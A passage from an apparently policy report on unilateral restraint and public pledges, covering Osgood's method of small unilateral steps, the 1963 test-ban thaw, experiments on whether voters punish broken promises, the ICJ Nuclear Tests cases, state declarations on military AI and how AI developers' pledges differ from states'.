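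3. It carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has agreed to anything, and lets the rival check.
4. It continues for some time without a response, but always keeps enough weapons to defend itself.
5. If the rival responds well, the steps get larger. If the rival takes advantage, the government retaliates just enough to restore the balance and then tries again.

Small steps limit the loss if the rival never responds, just as early detection limited Arden's loss from a matching promise.

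Another psychologist, Svenn Lindskold, reviewed the laboratory research in 1978 and concluded that it generally supported Osgood. In a typical experiment, a participant plays the prisoner's dilemma many times against a partner whose moves the experimenter controls. Lindskold and a colleague found that participants cooperated more with a partner who announced cooperative moves and then made them than with one who copied the participant's last move. But in these experiments, a partner who always follows through soon becomes easy to trust, and a participant who misjudges the partner loses only a little money.

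#### The thaw of 1963

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later described what followed as a partial test of Osgood's idea. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, the Soviet Union stopped jamming American radio broadcasts, and Khrushchev said it would stop making strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a direct communications link that month, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

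The sequence fits Osgood's method, but there are other explanations. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China and had reason to want better relations with the West. Both countries had also finished large series of atmospheric tests in late 1962. Kennedy announced in the same speech that Khrushchev had agreed to host talks on a test ban, so the speech can't have caused that decision.

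These events therefore support a modest version of Osgood's claim, that public steps can help two governments reach an agreement they already want. Bidgood and Revill similarly suggest, based on their cases, that a rival will interpret such steps correctly only if a fair amount of trust already exists.

Gorbachev's moratorium is a harder test because he kept it up for so long without a matching response. Bidgood and Revill cite scholars who think his persistence reduced Western suspicion and improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public. If so, the moratorium may have helped later negotiations even though it failed to stop American tests. Its effect is difficult to separate from that of everything else he did in those years to improve relations.

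### Whether voters punish broken promises

A public commitment constrains a leader only if voters would punish him for breaking it. The political scientist Michael Tomz tested whether they would in an experiment published in 2007. More than 1,100 American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and that it did. Others read that he had threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing.

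The United States stayed out in both stories, but making a threat and not carrying it out increased disapproval of the president by 16 percentage points, from 33 to 49 percent of respondents.

Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger showed in 2016 why that figure may exaggerate how much people care about broken promises. Some respondents may have disliked the president for threatening war in the first place. Kertzer and Brutger therefore added a version in which he made the threat and carried it out, and found that dislike of the threat explained part of the effect. Tomz's 16 points might, for example, break down like this:

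*16 = 7 for making the threat + 9 for not carrying it out*

An AI developer's pledge is usually a promise to hold back, so breaking one is most like a president joining a war after promising to stay out. In a 2015 study by Jack Levy and colleagues, respondents punished a president for breaking such a promise, but less than for backing down from a threat. This gives some support to Patell and Guest's doubts about whether voters would punish such a leader.

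### When a declaration binds a state

A state can also create a legal obligation just by making a public statement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. In 1974 the French president and his ministers said publicly that France would hold no more such tests after that summer.

In its *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974, the International Court of Justice ruled that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests. The court held that a public declaration creates an obligation if the state intends to be bound by it, even if no other state accepts it, replies to it or gives anything in return. It based this rule on good faith, since other countries are entitled to rely on what a state has publicly undertaken to do. It also said that judges should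 interpret such statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom. Because France was bound to stop testing, the court found that there was nothing left to decide.

In the 1974 Nuclear Tests cases, the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because it had intended to be bound. Contract law rarely makes a company's public pledge binding in this way, but the court's rule is hard to use. A court has to infer what the state intended, and it can hear a case only if the state has consented to its jurisdiction. France refused to take part in the proceedings. Its obligation was also narrow. New Zealand tried to reopen the case in 1995, when France was about to test underground, but the court refused because the original case had concerned only atmospheric tests.

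The American pledge on anti-satellite tests is public and specific, so a court might find it binding if it thought the United States had intended to be bound. Other governments don't seem to assume that the pledge is binding. In 2025 Italy proposed considering a legally binding version, which would have been unnecessary if the pledge already bound every state that had made it.

### State declarations about AI

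In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said humans would keep control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement.

The statement by Biden and Xi is narrower because it doesn't mention the information behind a decision. A president could comply with it by making the final decision himself, even if he relied on an AI system's false warning of incoming missiles. Neither statement required the governments to give up much, since few leaders would want to hand such a decision to AI, and outsiders can't inspect the software that a nuclear command uses.

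In February 2023 the United States published a declaration on the military use of AI. Countries that endorse it say they will test military AI systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it from the text before opening the declaration for endorsement that November. By late November 2024, 58 countries had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

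American support for such statements has since weakened. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present signed a separate non-binding statement on military AI. The United States and China declined, although the United States had supported the statements from the two previous summits, in 2023 and 2024. Declining to sign a new statement is different from withdrawing from an old one, but it gives other governments less reason to expect the United States to take the lead again.

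### How companies differ from states

In 1991, Bush needed a response from only the Soviet government. A frontier developer that wants the whole industry to slow down needs responses from several companies in more than one country. The pledge on anti-satellite tests shows how difficult this can be even with few rivals. Only four countries could carry out such tests, and three of them stayed out while dozens of other countries joined. Which companies join a developer's pledge therefore matters more than how many do.

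Bidgood and Revill suggest that one-sided steps work better when weapons development has slowed on both sides, as it had by 1991. This is discouraging for AI, where developers are still improving their models quickly. They also start their training runs at different times, so any pause will suit one company better than another.

States' experience with verification also applies to companies. States can detect a rival's nuclear explosion or satellite debris without its permission, and a company's rivals can see just as easily whether it has released a model. Training is more like biological research, where the same laboratory can do both permitted and forbidden work. For this reason, Christopher Park, another contributor to Bidgood and Revill's report, warns that greater openness about biology may not reassure a suspicious rival. He suggests that governments could at least disclose who reviews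 their secret research and how. A developer whose rule exempts safety research could similarly publish who decides what counts as safety research.

In 1991 both governments could save money by withdrawing weapons, which made restraint easier to defend at home. An AI developer that holds back a model saves some computing costs but loses sales, and its investors may object. The 1991 withdrawals are therefore a poor guide to whether companies will match an expensive limit, though they are a better guide to whether companies will match one that saves them money.

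Employees of AI companies can leave much more easily than Soviet weapons scientists could. The biologist Vladimir Pasechnik had to defect, and by then the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for well over a decade. An AI researcher who discovers a broken promise can resign and go to a journalist, though a confidentiality agreement might discourage her. A secret breach of an AI pledge should therefore come out sooner. But researchers who want to work on the most capable models can also leave for a rival, so a company that slows down alone risks losing them.

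Unlike states, companies are also subject to a government. Its competition laws make it risky for one chief executive to call another before announcing a slowdown, the way Bush called Gorbachev. But if one American developer keeps a limit and another ignores it, Congress can impose the limit on both, whereas no legislature could have made both Reagan and Gorbachev stop testing. A company's pledge is therefore potentially more useful than a state's, because it can become law for rivals that never agreed to it. But American law has limited reach over developers in China, so a limit that covered both countries would need both governments to act. They would face the same problems of trust and verification as the United States and the Soviet Union did.
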